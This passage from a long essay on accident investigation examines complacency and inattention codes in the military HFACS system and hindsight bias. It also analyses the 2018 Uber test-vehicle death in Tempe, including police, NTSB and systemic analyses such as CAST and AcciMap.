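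There is less room for outcome bias in ASRS reports than in accident files, because ASRS passes accidents on to the NTSB and the FAA, and most of the events it keeps ended harmlessly. But people can report only the lapses they noticed. A pilot who misses a warning that goes away by itself won't know to report it, so the reports can't be used to measure how common such lapses are.

In 1981 Earl Wiener, who studied how pilots work with automation, questioned the term in a paper titled *Complacency: Is the Term Useful for Air Safety?* He described complacency as a state with a low index of suspicion. SKYbrary now includes that phrase in a list of substitutes collected from the literature, alongside overconfidence, self-satisfaction and loss of situation awareness. Critics object that these substitutes don't solve the problem, since self-satisfaction is no easier to find in a controller's behaviour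 than complacency. Suspicion is perhaps the best of them, because a suspicious person checks more often and an observer can count the checks, but a coder working from an accident report rarely has such a count.

### HFACS and its four levels

Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) for the US Navy. They built it on James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when the holes in several layers of defence line up. HFACS gives the layers names:

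1. Unsafe acts, meaning the operator's errors and deliberate departures from the rules.
2. Preconditions for unsafe acts, such as fatigue, a confusing display or poor teamwork.
3. Unsafe supervision, such as pairing two inexperienced people.
4. Organisational influences, such as budgets, training programmes and written policy.

Shappell and Wiegmann listed complacency on the second level of HFACS, among the "adverse mental states". So a coder first finds that the operator did something unsafe and then uses complacency to explain why.

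In 2005 the US military services agreed on a joint version of HFACS with a numbered definition for every code. They later rewrote the complacency code once and then dropped it.

| Version | Code | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 6.02 | PC208 Complacency | Reduced conscious attention because of overconfidence, low motivation or a sense that others are in control |
| 7.0 | PC208 Complacency | A false sense of security, being unaware of hazards or ignoring them, and inattention to risks |
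| 8.0 | No complacency code among the mental conditions | "Over-reliance on automation" and "a false sense of security" become possible reasons for PC101 Inattention |

The version 6.02 definitions of complacency and inattention, in the Department of Defense's *Policy on the Collection and Analysis of Mishap Human Factors Data* (2005), both begin with a "state of reduced conscious attention". The inattention definition includes a sense of security, self-confidence and boredom among the causes. The two codes describe the same behaviour and differ only in its cause.

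The Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) Version 7.0* defines complacency partly in terms that depend on knowing the outcome. An operator who misses a silent failure is always unaware of the hazard, and once the failure has hurt someone, the operator's sense of security is obviously false in retrospect. Only the part of the definition about inattention to risks requires evidence of what the operator did.

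The current edition is the Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022), which the Air Force Safety Center still presents to investigators in its *DoD HFACS 8.0 Intro*. Sluss (2024), in *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System 8.0*, explains that the revisers removed emotion-laden language, changing "violations" to "known deviations", for example. They may have removed complacency for the same reason, though Sluss does not mention it.

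The idea behind the word "complacency" has survived, and it is arguably easier to apply now. An investigator who thinks a driver trusted his car too much could choose the code for overconfidence, which includes overestimating equipment, but the Department of Defense requires "strong evidence" that the driver went beyond what a reasonable person would have done. The investigator could instead choose inattention and give over-reliance on automation as the reason, which has no such condition. The only caution is that inattention should rarely be used alone.

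Version 8.0 also has a code for change blindness or inaccurate expectation, which would suit several of the crews in this report. It covers people whose expectations kept them from perceiving something they would easily have noticed if someone had pointed it out. The definition treats this as a universal limit of human attention, which is close to Dekker's account of the Turkish Airlines pilots and the word RETARD. An investigator should use this code instead of inattention if he "believes" that such a limit was involved. The choice between a personal lapse and a normal human limitation therefore depends on his opinion of what people can notice, which hindsight distorts.

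### One night shift, coded twice

In an invented case, an operator on a military base supervises the automatic filling of a fuel tank overnight. She is instructed to log the level every 15 minutes. The level often stays the same for an hour because the pump waits between deliveries. Just before 02:00 the sensor sticks at 71%, and a small grey dot appears beside the number to show the reading is no longer live. The dot has come and gone on other nights. She logs 71% at 02:00, 02:15 and 02:30, and does delivery paperwork in between.

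Ana codes the shift from this record alone. Ben also reads that at 02:40 the tank overflowed, the fuel caught fire and a driver died. Both use version 8.0.

| Question | Ana, who knows only the record | Ben, who knows that a driver died |
|---|---|---|
| What did the operator do or fail to do? | She logged the level on time. No unsafe act | She missed the dot three times. AE105, breakdown in visual scan |
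| What mental condition influenced the act? | There is no act to explain | PC101, inattention, because she relied too much on the automation |
| Did the equipment affect her? | The dot is too small and often means nothing. Worth reporting as a hazard | PE202, instrumentation and warning system issues |

Under version 7.0 Ben could have written "complacency" in the second row.

Ben learned two relevant things from the fire, that the reading was wrong and that the error mattered, but nothing about how the operator looked at her screen. Knowing about the fire still changed his coding in at least three places. He had to start from what she did or failed to do "that allowed the near-miss or mishap to occur", which encouraged him to find something. He also knew which mark on the screen to look for, and might otherwise have passed over the dot, as Ana nearly did. Once he had found an unsafe act,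 he had to explain it, because the Department of Defense states that every unsafe act will include at least one individual precondition. It has no matching rule for supervision or organisation.

Ana could not have used AE105 even if she had thought the operator careless, because its definition covers only a breakdown in scanning that resulted in a near miss or a mishap. The system has no code for an identical shift that ended without either.

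Ben's choice in the third row affects the rest of the analysis. The Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) Handbook Version 8.0* requires an investigator who picks a code for the technological environment to also work out which organisational codes apply and report the hazard to the equipment's supplier. If Ben had stopped at inattention, the handbook would only have advised him to pair it with another code, and a second code for the operator's mental state would have been enough.

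The version 8.0 guidance would help Ben. Investigators settle the causes before they open the list of codes, then write an evidence-based statement for each code. If they struggle to write one, the code probably does not apply. Ben would struggle to write one for inattention, because his only evidence is that the operator missed the dot. Version 6.02 gave less protection. It suggested that investigators "start with the event outcome" and "probe backwards", which is the direction of reasoning that Dekker warned against. Investigators are also under pressure to assign a code, since Sluss notes that they cannot submit most Air Force reports without one.

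### How far coders agree

If a code describes something in the record, different coders should choose it for the same reports. Anne Olsen and Steven Shorrock tested this in 2010 at an Australian Defence Force air traffic control unit, using the force's adapted version of HFACS. They compared many coders' choices on two incident reports, one coder's choices with the original analysts' on a larger set, and four people's choices with their own earlier ones. Agreement was low in all three comparisons, both for single descriptors and for the broader categories above them. The participants also doubted that anyone could use the system consistently.

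In 2015 Tara Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell reviewed the published reliability studies and reached a more favourable conclusion. Most studies reported acceptable agreement, and agreement was higher where coders had more training and where users had changed the original framework less. Wiegmann and Shappell created HFACS, so they had a stake in the answer, but the findings fit the Australian result reasonably well, because the Defence Force had changed the framework.

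Acceptable agreement across a whole framework says little about one rare code. Suppose Ana and Ben each code 100 reports and each finds complacency in 10 of them, but they pick the same report only 4 times. They agree on those 4 and on the 84 reports that neither of them flagged, for 88% agreement. Much of that is luck, though. Two people who each applied the label at random to 10% of reports would agree $0.1\times0.1+0.9\times0.9=82\%$ of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that removes chance agreement, is

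$$\kappa=\frac{0.88-0.82}{1-0.82}\approx 0.33$$

Most scales rate this agreement as poor to fair. The two coders agreed on 4 of the 16 reports that at least one of them coded as complacency. If one coder chose "complacency" and the other "inattention" for the remaining 12, merging the two codes would remove the disagreement without adding any information about the operators. Version 8.0 may improve the agreement figures in this way.

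Agreement between coders also does not protect against hindsight bias. Two coders who both read that a driver died can make the same mistake and still reach a perfect kappa. To detect the bias, researchers would have to give some coders the report without the outcome, as Plaum and colleagues did with Dutch doctors.

### The case for counting

Defenders of coding can fairly reply that a single report, however well argued, cannot show a pattern. One crash cannot show that pilots regularly miss a certain kind of mode change, just as one patient could not show doctors what causes lung cancer. Cheaney and Billings, in *Application of the Epidemiological Model in Studying Human Error in Aviation*, describe epidemiology as one basis of ASRS's original design, with analysts breaking each report down into events and factors.

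Finding inattention in, say, 40% of accidents would matter only if inattention were less common on shifts that end well, and neither ASRS nor the military database contains ordinary shifts. Version 7.0 of the military's HFACS skewed the sample further, because investigators had to assign detailed codes for the most serious accidents, classes A and B, and for physiological events, but those codes were optional for the milder classes C and D. The detailed records therefore overrepresent the cases in which outcome bias should be strongest. Under version 8.0, investigators are supposed to code near misses with the same rigour, which is an improvement if they have time for it.

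Changes to the list of codes can also create trends. The complacency code disappears from the data with the switch to version 8.0, and inattention probably rises, even if operators' behavior hasn't changed. People also repeat totals without checking them. The Department of Defense wrote in its version 6.02 guide that human error helps to cause 80 to 90 percent of mishaps and is present without being a cause in a further 50 to 60 percent, which adds up to well over 100 percent.

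ASRS was useful in its first months, before its computers were ready to count anything. Staff read the reports and sent out 130 alert bulletins. By mid-August they had 108 replies, and in 70 of those cases somebody had fixed the problem, was fixing it or had promised to. Billings and colleagues still expected the more valuable insights to come from studying many reports together.

The stronger defence of HFACS is that it makes investigators look beyond the operator. Version 7.0 required them to answer yes or no to whether the equipment affected the person, whether supervisors had failed to assess a known hazard, and whether an organisation's policy had created an unsafe situation. An investigator who applied those questions to the San Antonio crash would have had to consider the timer that a brief glance could reset, which the NTSB left out of its probable cause. A list of codes does not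 show how one level influenced another, as methods such as AcciMap and CAST try to do, but required questions make the higher levels harder to overlook. In version 8.0, however, the individual level is the only one at which investigators must always give an explanation for an unsafe act, which works against the operator.

Researchers have begun to use language models for HFACS coding. *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis* (2025) drew on the NTSB's accident database and trained a model with a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers against one another and reinforces the better ones. A model like this could code thousands of reports by one consistent standard. But if its training examples come from people who knew how each flight ended, it will probably learn their biases too. Because the model is fast, researchers could test this by deleting the ending from every narrative,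 running the model on both versions, and counting how often it assigns "inattention" only when the narrative includes a fatal ending.

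## The Uber test-vehicle death in Tempe in 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo driving itself along North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was developing the driving system and paid Rafaela Vasquez to supervise it from behind the wheel. A camera was filming her face, so a coder who classified her conduct as "inattention" would easily have found evidence for it.

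Vasquez's duties were narrower than a pilot's or a watch officer's. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber told its operators to watch the road and the system, keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, take over in an emergency, and note unusual events on a tablet. Uber also banned phones and trained operators to scan for jaywalkers. Since her training, Vasquez had completed this 11-mile loop in autonomous mode 73 times.

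### The last six seconds

The car was doing about 44 mph in the right-hand lane when its radar detected Herzberg, who was crossing from the left. The NTSB used the car's logs and cabin video to reconstruct what followed.

| Seconds before impact | The driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet away and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
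| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as "other", an unknown object, and treats her as stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, at first stationary and then travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Returns to "other", now partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
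| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle in the car's path. It is too late to steer around her, and the system begins holding back the brakes | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back the brakes | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a gentle slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

Each time the software relabeled Herzberg, it discarded her tracking history, so it kept treating her as a newly detected object as she walked across the road. It also used the label to predict an object's path. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would normally travel along that lane, and that an "other" object would stay where it was. Uber's design made no allowance for jaywalkers, and the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

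Uber deliberately delayed the braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. When only braking harder than 0.71 g could prevent a collision, the system waited one second before acting. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the system did not signal that it was waiting. If it could no longer avoid the collision after that second, it did not brake hard to reduce the impact. Vasquez heard the first alert 0.2 seconds before the crash.

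The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic braking, which Uber switched off whenever its system was driving. Uber and Volvo both considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's movement. Its system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before impact, avoiding her in 17 variations and hitting her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, ran a track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot.

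Automatic braking would probably have helped more than Volvo's collision warning. About 19 minutes before the crash, Uber's system alerted Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. That alert was less urgent than a collision warning, but if she had taken as long to respond to Volvo's warning, she would have been too late.

### What the camera recorded

Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds. The Tempe police counted 204 downward looks in nine video clips, according to Gizmodo. KJZZ's *Police Report Faults Back-Up Driver In Deadly Autonomous Uber Crash* (2018) gives the period as 22 minutes, which works out at one look every six or seven seconds.

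Vasquez's longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 mph to cover about a third of a mile. It came on the first loop, 23.5 minutes before the crash, on the same section of Mill Avenue, and nothing happened. A reviewer who saw only this clip and didn't know that anyone later died could still say that Vasquez was not doing her job.

The standard she fell short of also existed before the crash. Uber had banned phones, and Arizona law forbids watching video while driving. Her conduct therefore meets Moray and Inagaki's test for complacency, regardless of whether she missed the pedestrian.

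The evidence that Vasquez was using a phone is nearly as good. The cabin camera showed her take one out of a backpack before the drive and put it at the bottom of the console, and her Hulu account was streaming a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., a period that includes the crash at 9:58. Vasquez told the NTSB that her own phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet, but the tablet recorded no touches after she reengaged the system 19 minutes before the crash. Her statement is weaker evidence of her state of mind than the false buoy report on the Royal Majesty, because the second officer made his report before the accident and she made hers afterward, when she knew what was at stake.

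The phone lay outside the camera's view, so the video does not show what was on its screen. The Hulu records would be the same if the operator had only been listening, though that wouldn't explain her 26.5-second look at the console. According to Sperling (2018), in *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu*, the police said she looked back at the road 0.5 seconds before the impact, while the NTSB says about 1 second. Either way, she had too little time to stop.

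### Three official readings

The police, the NTSB and the prosecutors were answering different questions about these seconds.

| Who and when | Question | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe police, June 2018 | Could the driver have avoided the crash? | Yes. It was "entirely avoidable" and would not have happened if Vasquez had been monitoring the car and the road |
| Yavapai County Attorney, March 2019 | Should Uber face criminal charges? | No |
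| NTSB, November 2019 | Why did it happen, and how can others prevent the next one? | Probable cause: Vasquez failed to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. Contributing factors: Uber's risk assessment, its oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency, all stemming from a poor safety culture. Also Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing |
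| Maricopa County prosecutors, 2020 to 2023 | Should Vasquez face criminal charges? | Yes. They charged her with negligent homicide and later accepted a guilty plea to endangerment |

The NTSB names far more background factors in its statement of cause than it did for San Antonio, though it still puts the operator first. It addressed none of its six recommendations to operators. Much of its evidence against Uber predates the crash, so hindsight has less influence on it. Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, while its software made no allowance for them. It had cabin cameras but rarely reviewed the video. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, retraining nine and dismissing nine. Uber therefore knew before Herzberg's death that some of the operators it relied on as a last defence were looking at their phones. The NTSB's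 evidence was useful to researchers who later re-analysed the crash with systemic methods.

Hindsight is easier to find in the statement that Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, attached to the report. He wrote that the sequence of events was "predictable except for the exact time and place". That may be true of some crash involving a distracted operator, but it is doubtful for this one, which also required a jaywalker, repeated misclassification by the software and a badly timed glance. He also noted that the Volvo system was, "in hindsight", better able to detect a pedestrian. Uber's engineers had a technical reason for switching it off, but failing to replace everything it could do was a poor choice given what they knew then.

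The prosecutors' decision on Uber can't be tested in this way. Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County Attorney, explained in a letter that her office had taken over the case because the Maricopa County Attorney's office had previously worked with Uber (Polk, 2019). She found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, and her office gave no further reasons (Jones Day, 2019). She also returned the case against Vasquez to Maricopa County and recommended expert analysis of the collision video. She asked what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen" that night (Fortune, 2019). Measurements can help establish what that person would have seen, but judging what they should have seen also requires a standard.

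Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on September 15, 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. On July 28, 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported. If she completed probation, the court could reduce the felony to a misdemeanour. The original charge carried at least a year in prison, KTNV reported.

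Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether an attentive operator would have saved Herzberg. The lesser offence, endangerment, also fits the evidence better, because in Arizona it means recklessly putting someone at substantial risk of imminent death or injury, whether or not anyone dies. The outcome still mattered a great deal. The 18 operators whom Uber had caught with phones lost their jobs or went back to training, while Vasquez got a criminal conviction. Her conduct may well have been worse than theirs, but it is hard to imagine a prosecutor pursuing her for the 26.5-second look on the first loop. The only person convicted was the one in the driver's seat, which also fits Madeleine Elish's account of how blame falls on the nearest human.

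### The police calculation

The police had to show that the crash was avoidable, because if nobody could have stopped in time then Vasquez's distraction made no difference to the outcome. Their reasoning went roughly as follows, according to Marc Green, a human factors consultant, in *Death By Uber Part 2*, and an article from Voice Media Group:

1. An officer drove the Volvo towards a colleague standing in the road with a bicycle, at 5 mph and at night, and could see her from 637 feet.
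2. The police multiplied this distance by 0.67 to represent a wider range of drivers, by 0.5 because an ordinary driver would not be expecting a pedestrian, and by about 0.67 again to cover 85% of drivers. That left 143 feet, or 2.2 seconds at 44 mph.
3. A textbook suggested that a driver would take between 0.6 and 1.25 seconds to respond.
4. Braking would have delayed the car by 0.57 seconds. In that time Herzberg would have walked another 2.64 feet, and she needed 2.1 feet to get clear.

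The margin in the last step is about six inches. If braking had delayed the car by 0.45 seconds instead of 0.57, the same method would have shown a collision. The phrase "entirely avoidable" does not convey how small this margin is.

Green's strongest objection to the first step is that the test pedestrian stood in the wrong place. When the Volvo was 637 feet away, nearly 10 seconds before the impact, Herzberg was probably still on the median, perhaps partly hidden by brush. By Green's measurements, the officer with the bicycle stood about 22 feet from the point of impact, a spot Herzberg reached when the car was only about 220 feet away. (Green gives 323 feet, but he made a multiplication error.) The NTSB describes the officer as standing just off the median curb, which would be further from the car's lane, but Herzberg had probably not reached that spot either when the car was 637 feet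 away.

Green then applies the police corrections to the NTSB's 350 feet and gets 79 feet, which would make the crash unavoidable for many drivers. That figure is too short, because the 350 feet was the car's distance from Herzberg when its radar first detected her, and nothing suggests that it was the greatest distance at which a person could have seen her.

The NTSB used a simpler method, based on the curve in the road. Drivers rarely look outside their lane while steering round a curve, and the Volvo did not come out of its curve until 3.9 seconds before the impact, when it was about 243 feet away. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could still have stopped by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of that point. It seems to have reached this figure by subtracting the 2.1 seconds needed to stop from the time to impact. But a braking car covers less ground in the same time than one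 at constant speed. Stopping from 44 mph at 0.92 g takes about 70 feet, so the driver would have had about 2.6 seconds, or a little less allowing for the brakes to take hold.

An alert driver would probably have had time to stop. Even full braking just one second before the impact would have cut the speed to roughly 15 mph, and people are much more likely to survive being hit at that speed than at 39 mph. I think the NTSB's wording, that an attentive operator "would likely have had sufficient time" to avoid the crash or mitigate the impact, is about right, and the police wording is too strong.

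But neither calculation fully describes Vasquez's situation. The police accounted for a driver's gaze only by assuming that she was watching the road ahead. Herzberg came from the left, and Green points out that a pedestrian on a steady collision course stays at nearly the same angle to the driver and seems to loom up only in the last half to three-quarters of a second. The textbook's range also applies after a driver has noticed an object roughly straight ahead. For someone at the edge of vision, Green adds 0.25 to 0.30 seconds for the eye to move. That would use up some of the 2.6 seconds, but far from all.

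The police allowed for surprise by halving the distance. Green traces the halving to a 1938 experiment in which drivers came upon a dummy in their own lane, so it may not apply to a pedestrian crossing from the side. He also thinks Vasquez would have expected the car to ask her to take over if something was wrong. It's unclear whether anybody had told her that the system could recognise an emergency and wait a second without alerting her. But she had less excuse than an ordinary driver for being surprised by a jaywalker, since Uber had trained her to look for them and she told the NTSB that operators routinely met them.

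The police made no allowance for how long Vasquez had been monitoring the car. It had been on public roads for 39 minutes and had driven itself for the last 19 without her having to intervene. The NTSB acknowledged, as Dekker had after the Turkish Airlines crash, that people monitor reliable automation badly. In Visual Expert, the first part of his analysis, Green argues that the NTSB contradicted this research when it agreed with the police that Vasquez caused the crash. But the NTSB could consistently hold that an attentive operator would have stopped and that few people stay attentive in this job. It did not estimate how many operators, 39 minutes into a shift with their phones put away, would have noticed Herzberg in time. In San Antonio, the investigators had another motorist who had just avoided the stopped car, but in Tempe they had nobody to compare Vasquez with.

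### Alone on the same loop

The evidence of what Vasquez did is strong, but the evidence of why she did it is much weaker. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Landsberg asked why anyone would do this, and answered that she had made the same trip successfully 73 times. The research the NTSB cites for complacency, which includes Moray and Inagaki's critique of the term and the agency's own report on the Royal Majesty, is general and doesn't show how much Vasquez trusted this car.

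The operator may have trusted the car completely, been bored by a job that gave her almost nothing to do, or learned that nobody was checking on her. Many people watch a phone at work without having a view on how reliable the equipment is. If she trusted the car too much, showing her its failures might have helped. If she was bored, she needed shorter shifts or more to do. If she thought nobody was checking, someone had to start watching the cabin video.

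Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a tablet and removed the second person, which let it run more cars. Vasquez began training in the second role and switched to working alone on October 25, less than five months before the crash. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB thought a second operator would have provided another pair of eyes and reminded the driver of her duties. That seems likely, since few people would stream a talent show for 40 minutes beside a colleague. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators and installed a camera that chimes and alerts a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

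Uber's recordings might have helped distinguish between some of these explanations. Growing trust or boredom would be a good explanation if Vasquez's downward looks had increased gradually over her 73 runs, but the lack of a second operator would be a better one if they had begun in the week she started working alone. The NTSB analysed only the trip that ended in the crash and found no evidence that Uber had ever reviewed her earlier videos. The timing of the 18 phone violations might also have helped, but the NTSB doesn't report how many came before and after the second operators left. Uber checked the videos infrequently and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation, so the true number of violations was probably higher.

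An analyst could have made the missing comparison with the same recordings. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators often encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. The analyst could have selected encounters in which nobody was hurt and a lone operator was watching the road, then measured how soon the operator reached for the brake.

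## Systemic accident analysis and its critics

Comparing Vasquez with other lone operators would show how unusual her conduct was, but not why Uber had sent her out alone. Safety researchers have developed methods for answering such questions with systemic explanations, which trace an accident to design, organisation and regulation as well as to the operator.

### From the operator to the organisation

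Herbert Heinrich, whose domino model of 1931 shaped early accident prevention, blamed 88% of accidents on human error. According to Dien, Dechy and Guillaume (2012), in *Accident investigation*, engineers in the nuclear industry looked mainly for technical faults through the 1970s. The industry turned to operators' errors after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and to "safety culture", which included managers' conduct, after Chernobyl in 1986.

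HFACS builds on the work of the psychologist James Reason, who distinguished active failures, the errors and rule-breaking of people at the controls, from latent conditions, the weaknesses that designers, managers or regulators create beforehand. A latent condition can exist for years without causing harm until it coincides with an active failure. On the Royal Majesty, the installer never connected the GPS receiver's external alarm, which made little difference until the antenna cable came loose.

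In 1997 Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, argued that people at every level of a system share responsibility for its safety, from legislators down to operators. He also described how economic and other pressures cause organisations to drift into unsafe practice. His AcciMap is a diagram of an accident with a row for each level, usually from government at the top to equipment at the bottom. The analyst writes decisions and events in boxes on each row and draws arrows from each box to the ones it influenced.

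In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, proposed a model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). She wanted models that would "go beyond assigning blame" and help engineers learn about all the factors involved. She treats safety as a problem of control. A pilot controls an aircraft, an airline controls its pilots and a regulator controls the airline, and each has to keep what it controls within safe limits. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, lists what a controller needs: a goal, a way to act, feedback, and a model of the thing it controls. Accidents often happen when that model stops matching reality. The Royal Majesty's officers believed the GPS was still receiving satellite signals, and for the first day they got little feedback to correct that belief.

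### CAST applied to Tempe

CAST (Causal Analysis using Systems Theory) is the accident analysis method based on STAMP. MIT-(IC)3's *Cyber Safety* (2015), a presentation on the theft of customer data from the retailer TJX, lists CAST's nine steps. The right-hand column below applies them to the Tempe crash, using facts mostly from the NTSB's final report.

| Step | At Tempe |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the system and its hazard | A test car on public roads. The hazard is that it drives towards someone while neither the software nor the operator is ready to brake |
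| 2. State the safety requirements | The software or the operator must always be able to stop the car in time |
| 3. Draw the control structure | Vasquez supervised the car, Uber's managers supervised her, and Arizona oversaw Uber |
| 4. List the immediate events | The last six seconds, including Vasquez's look at the console |
| 5. Analyse the physical system | The software discarded Herzberg's tracking history each time it relabelled her, and Volvo's automatic braking was off |
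| 6. Move up the control structure | Why Uber put one person in the car, and why Arizona let it test with so little oversight |
| 7. Examine coordination and communication | The software did not tell Vasquez that it was holding back the brakes, and managers rarely looked at the cabin video |
| 8. Look for changes over time | Uber removed the second operator less than five months before the crash |
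| 9. Make recommendations | Among others, restore the second operator and alert a supervisor when the driver looks away, both of which Uber did |

According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the analyst also records the safety responsibilities of each person or organisation in the control structure, its unsafe actions, the context that explains them and any flaws in its mental model. This is close to Dekker's local rationality, extended to managers and regulators. Uber's managers were responsible for making sure that operators watched the road, and one of their unsafe actions was to leave most of the cabin video unreviewed. The context included a wish to run more cars.

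The entry for mental models can lead to the same circular reasoning as the word "inattention". An analyst could write that Vasquez believed the car would alert her to any emergency, but nobody has established that she believed this.

Looking for changes over time is probably the most useful step here, because it would lead an analyst to ask for the videos of Vasquez's earlier loops.

### Eight methods and one crash

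*Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2019) analysed the Tempe crash with eight methods, including AcciMap, CAST, HFACS and the older fault tree. The analysis relied on the NTSB's short preliminary report and news stories because the final report was not yet out. The AcciMap covers 19 actors and 39 decisions, actions and events on eight levels, and was the basis for 21 recommendations. Several of these concern matters that would not come up if the only question were whether Vasquez was watching the road.

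| Finding | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| A paved part of the median looked like a crossing and lay on the direct way to a homeless shelter. The signs against crossing there were small and unlit | Fence off such medians and improve the lighting |
| No international or national standards covered the testing of automated cars. Uber had come to Arizona after California revoked its cars' registrations in a dispute over permits | Write standards and laws, and require permits |
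| One person had to watch the road, the instruments and Uber's display, and make notes on a tablet, in eight-hour shifts | Analyse the operator's workload, and use two operators who swap tasks |
| Uber's engineers had switched off Volvo's automatic braking | Leave it on |

The finding about the median is the best argument for the method. It offers a reason why Herzberg crossed where she did, and a city could act on it whatever car companies do.

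Ten of the 21 recommendations are similar requests, spread across the top four levels, for standards, laws or permits for automated cars and their testing. Only one, putting phones in the glovebox before driving off, is mainly about the operator's conduct.

The NTSB's final report later exposed some weak points in the analysis. Stanton and colleagues attributed the lack of emergency braking to the Volvo system being switched off, and did not know that Uber's own software also waited a second before acting. They recommended leaving the Volvo system on without addressing the problem that its radar and Uber's used the same frequencies. In their CAST analysis, they concluded that the failures were mainly of control rather than feedback, but Uber's neglect of its cabin video was a serious feedback failure. Analysts using an AcciMap are prompted to ask about the company and the state, but they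 still have to find the answers in records and interviews. At Tempe, the NTSB's access to Uber's records revealed more about the company than the choice among eight methods did.

Stanton and colleagues rated AcciMap the best of the eight methods overall. They judged the methods partly by their own assessment and partly against Rasmussen's principles of accident causation, and they concede that AcciMap's good result on those principles is unsurprising, since Rasmussen devised AcciMap. It met six of the seven principles, missing only the drift from safe to unsafe practice, which matters a great deal at Tempe. Stanton and colleagues also note that most of the methods have little or no evidence that different analysts would reach the same result or that the result would be right.

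### Finding what one looks for

In 2009, safety researcher Erik Hollnagel argued with Jonas Lundberg and Carl Rollenhagen that assumptions steer an investigation, an idea Hollnagel calls "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". Leveson had similarly argued that accident models can filter the facts investigators consider or push them to consider facts they usually leave out.

In the fault tree, one of the eight analyses of the Tempe crash, Stanton and colleagues attributed the operator's alleged phone use to long, repetitive shifts, being alone and "a sense of complacency" about the automation. In the CAST analysis, they wrote that Uber's training had not guarded against phone use. The evidence was the same, but the change of method shifted their focus from the operator's state of mind to a company's omission. They had little evidence for either explanation, and Uber had in fact banned phones.

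In the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2019), a journal for chemical engineers, Hollnagel and Fiona Macleod cite the Chernobyl reports as an example. In 1986, international experts stressed the operators' errors and violations, but by 1992 they gave much more weight to the reactor's design. The example is weaker than it seems because the 1986 report already mentioned reactor features that made the errors worse. It also relied on a Soviet delegation's account, so some of the change may have come from better information.

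Investigators' beliefs about what causes accidents also seem to differ by industry. *Human and organizational biases affecting the management of safety* (Reiman and Rollenhagen, 2011) cites a Swedish study in which investigators in some branches, such as rail, tended to believe in individual error as a cause, while those in others paid more attention to working conditions. Railway accidents may differ from hospital accidents, though, so the investigators may have formed these beliefs from the accidents they investigated.

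In *Accident Report Interpretation*, Heraghty, Dekker and Rae (2018) randomly gave 93 construction staff one of three accounts of the same real accident and asked each to suggest three corrective actions. A fitter on a London construction project had knocked a 3.8 kg tool off a scaffold. It fell 16 metres and landed about 3 metres from another crew, injuring nobody. The first account was the company's original report, which dwelt on what the crew had done wrong. The second had a one-paragraph summary and an analysis of strengths and weaknesses in areas such as briefings and tools. The third gave the story of each person involved, word for word, and listed the constraints they had worked under.

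Readers of the original report aimed 28% of their proposals at people, for example through retraining or discipline, compared with 8% for readers of the analysis of strengths and weaknesses and 5% for readers of the personal stories. All four proposals for punishment, which included immediately dismissing the crew, came from readers of the original report.

The four punishments are too few to prove much. If four different people wrote them, the probability of all four landing in that group by chance is about 1%, but if two people wrote them, it is about 11%. The larger difference is more convincing, but the researchers' test treats each proposal as independent, even though most people wrote three.

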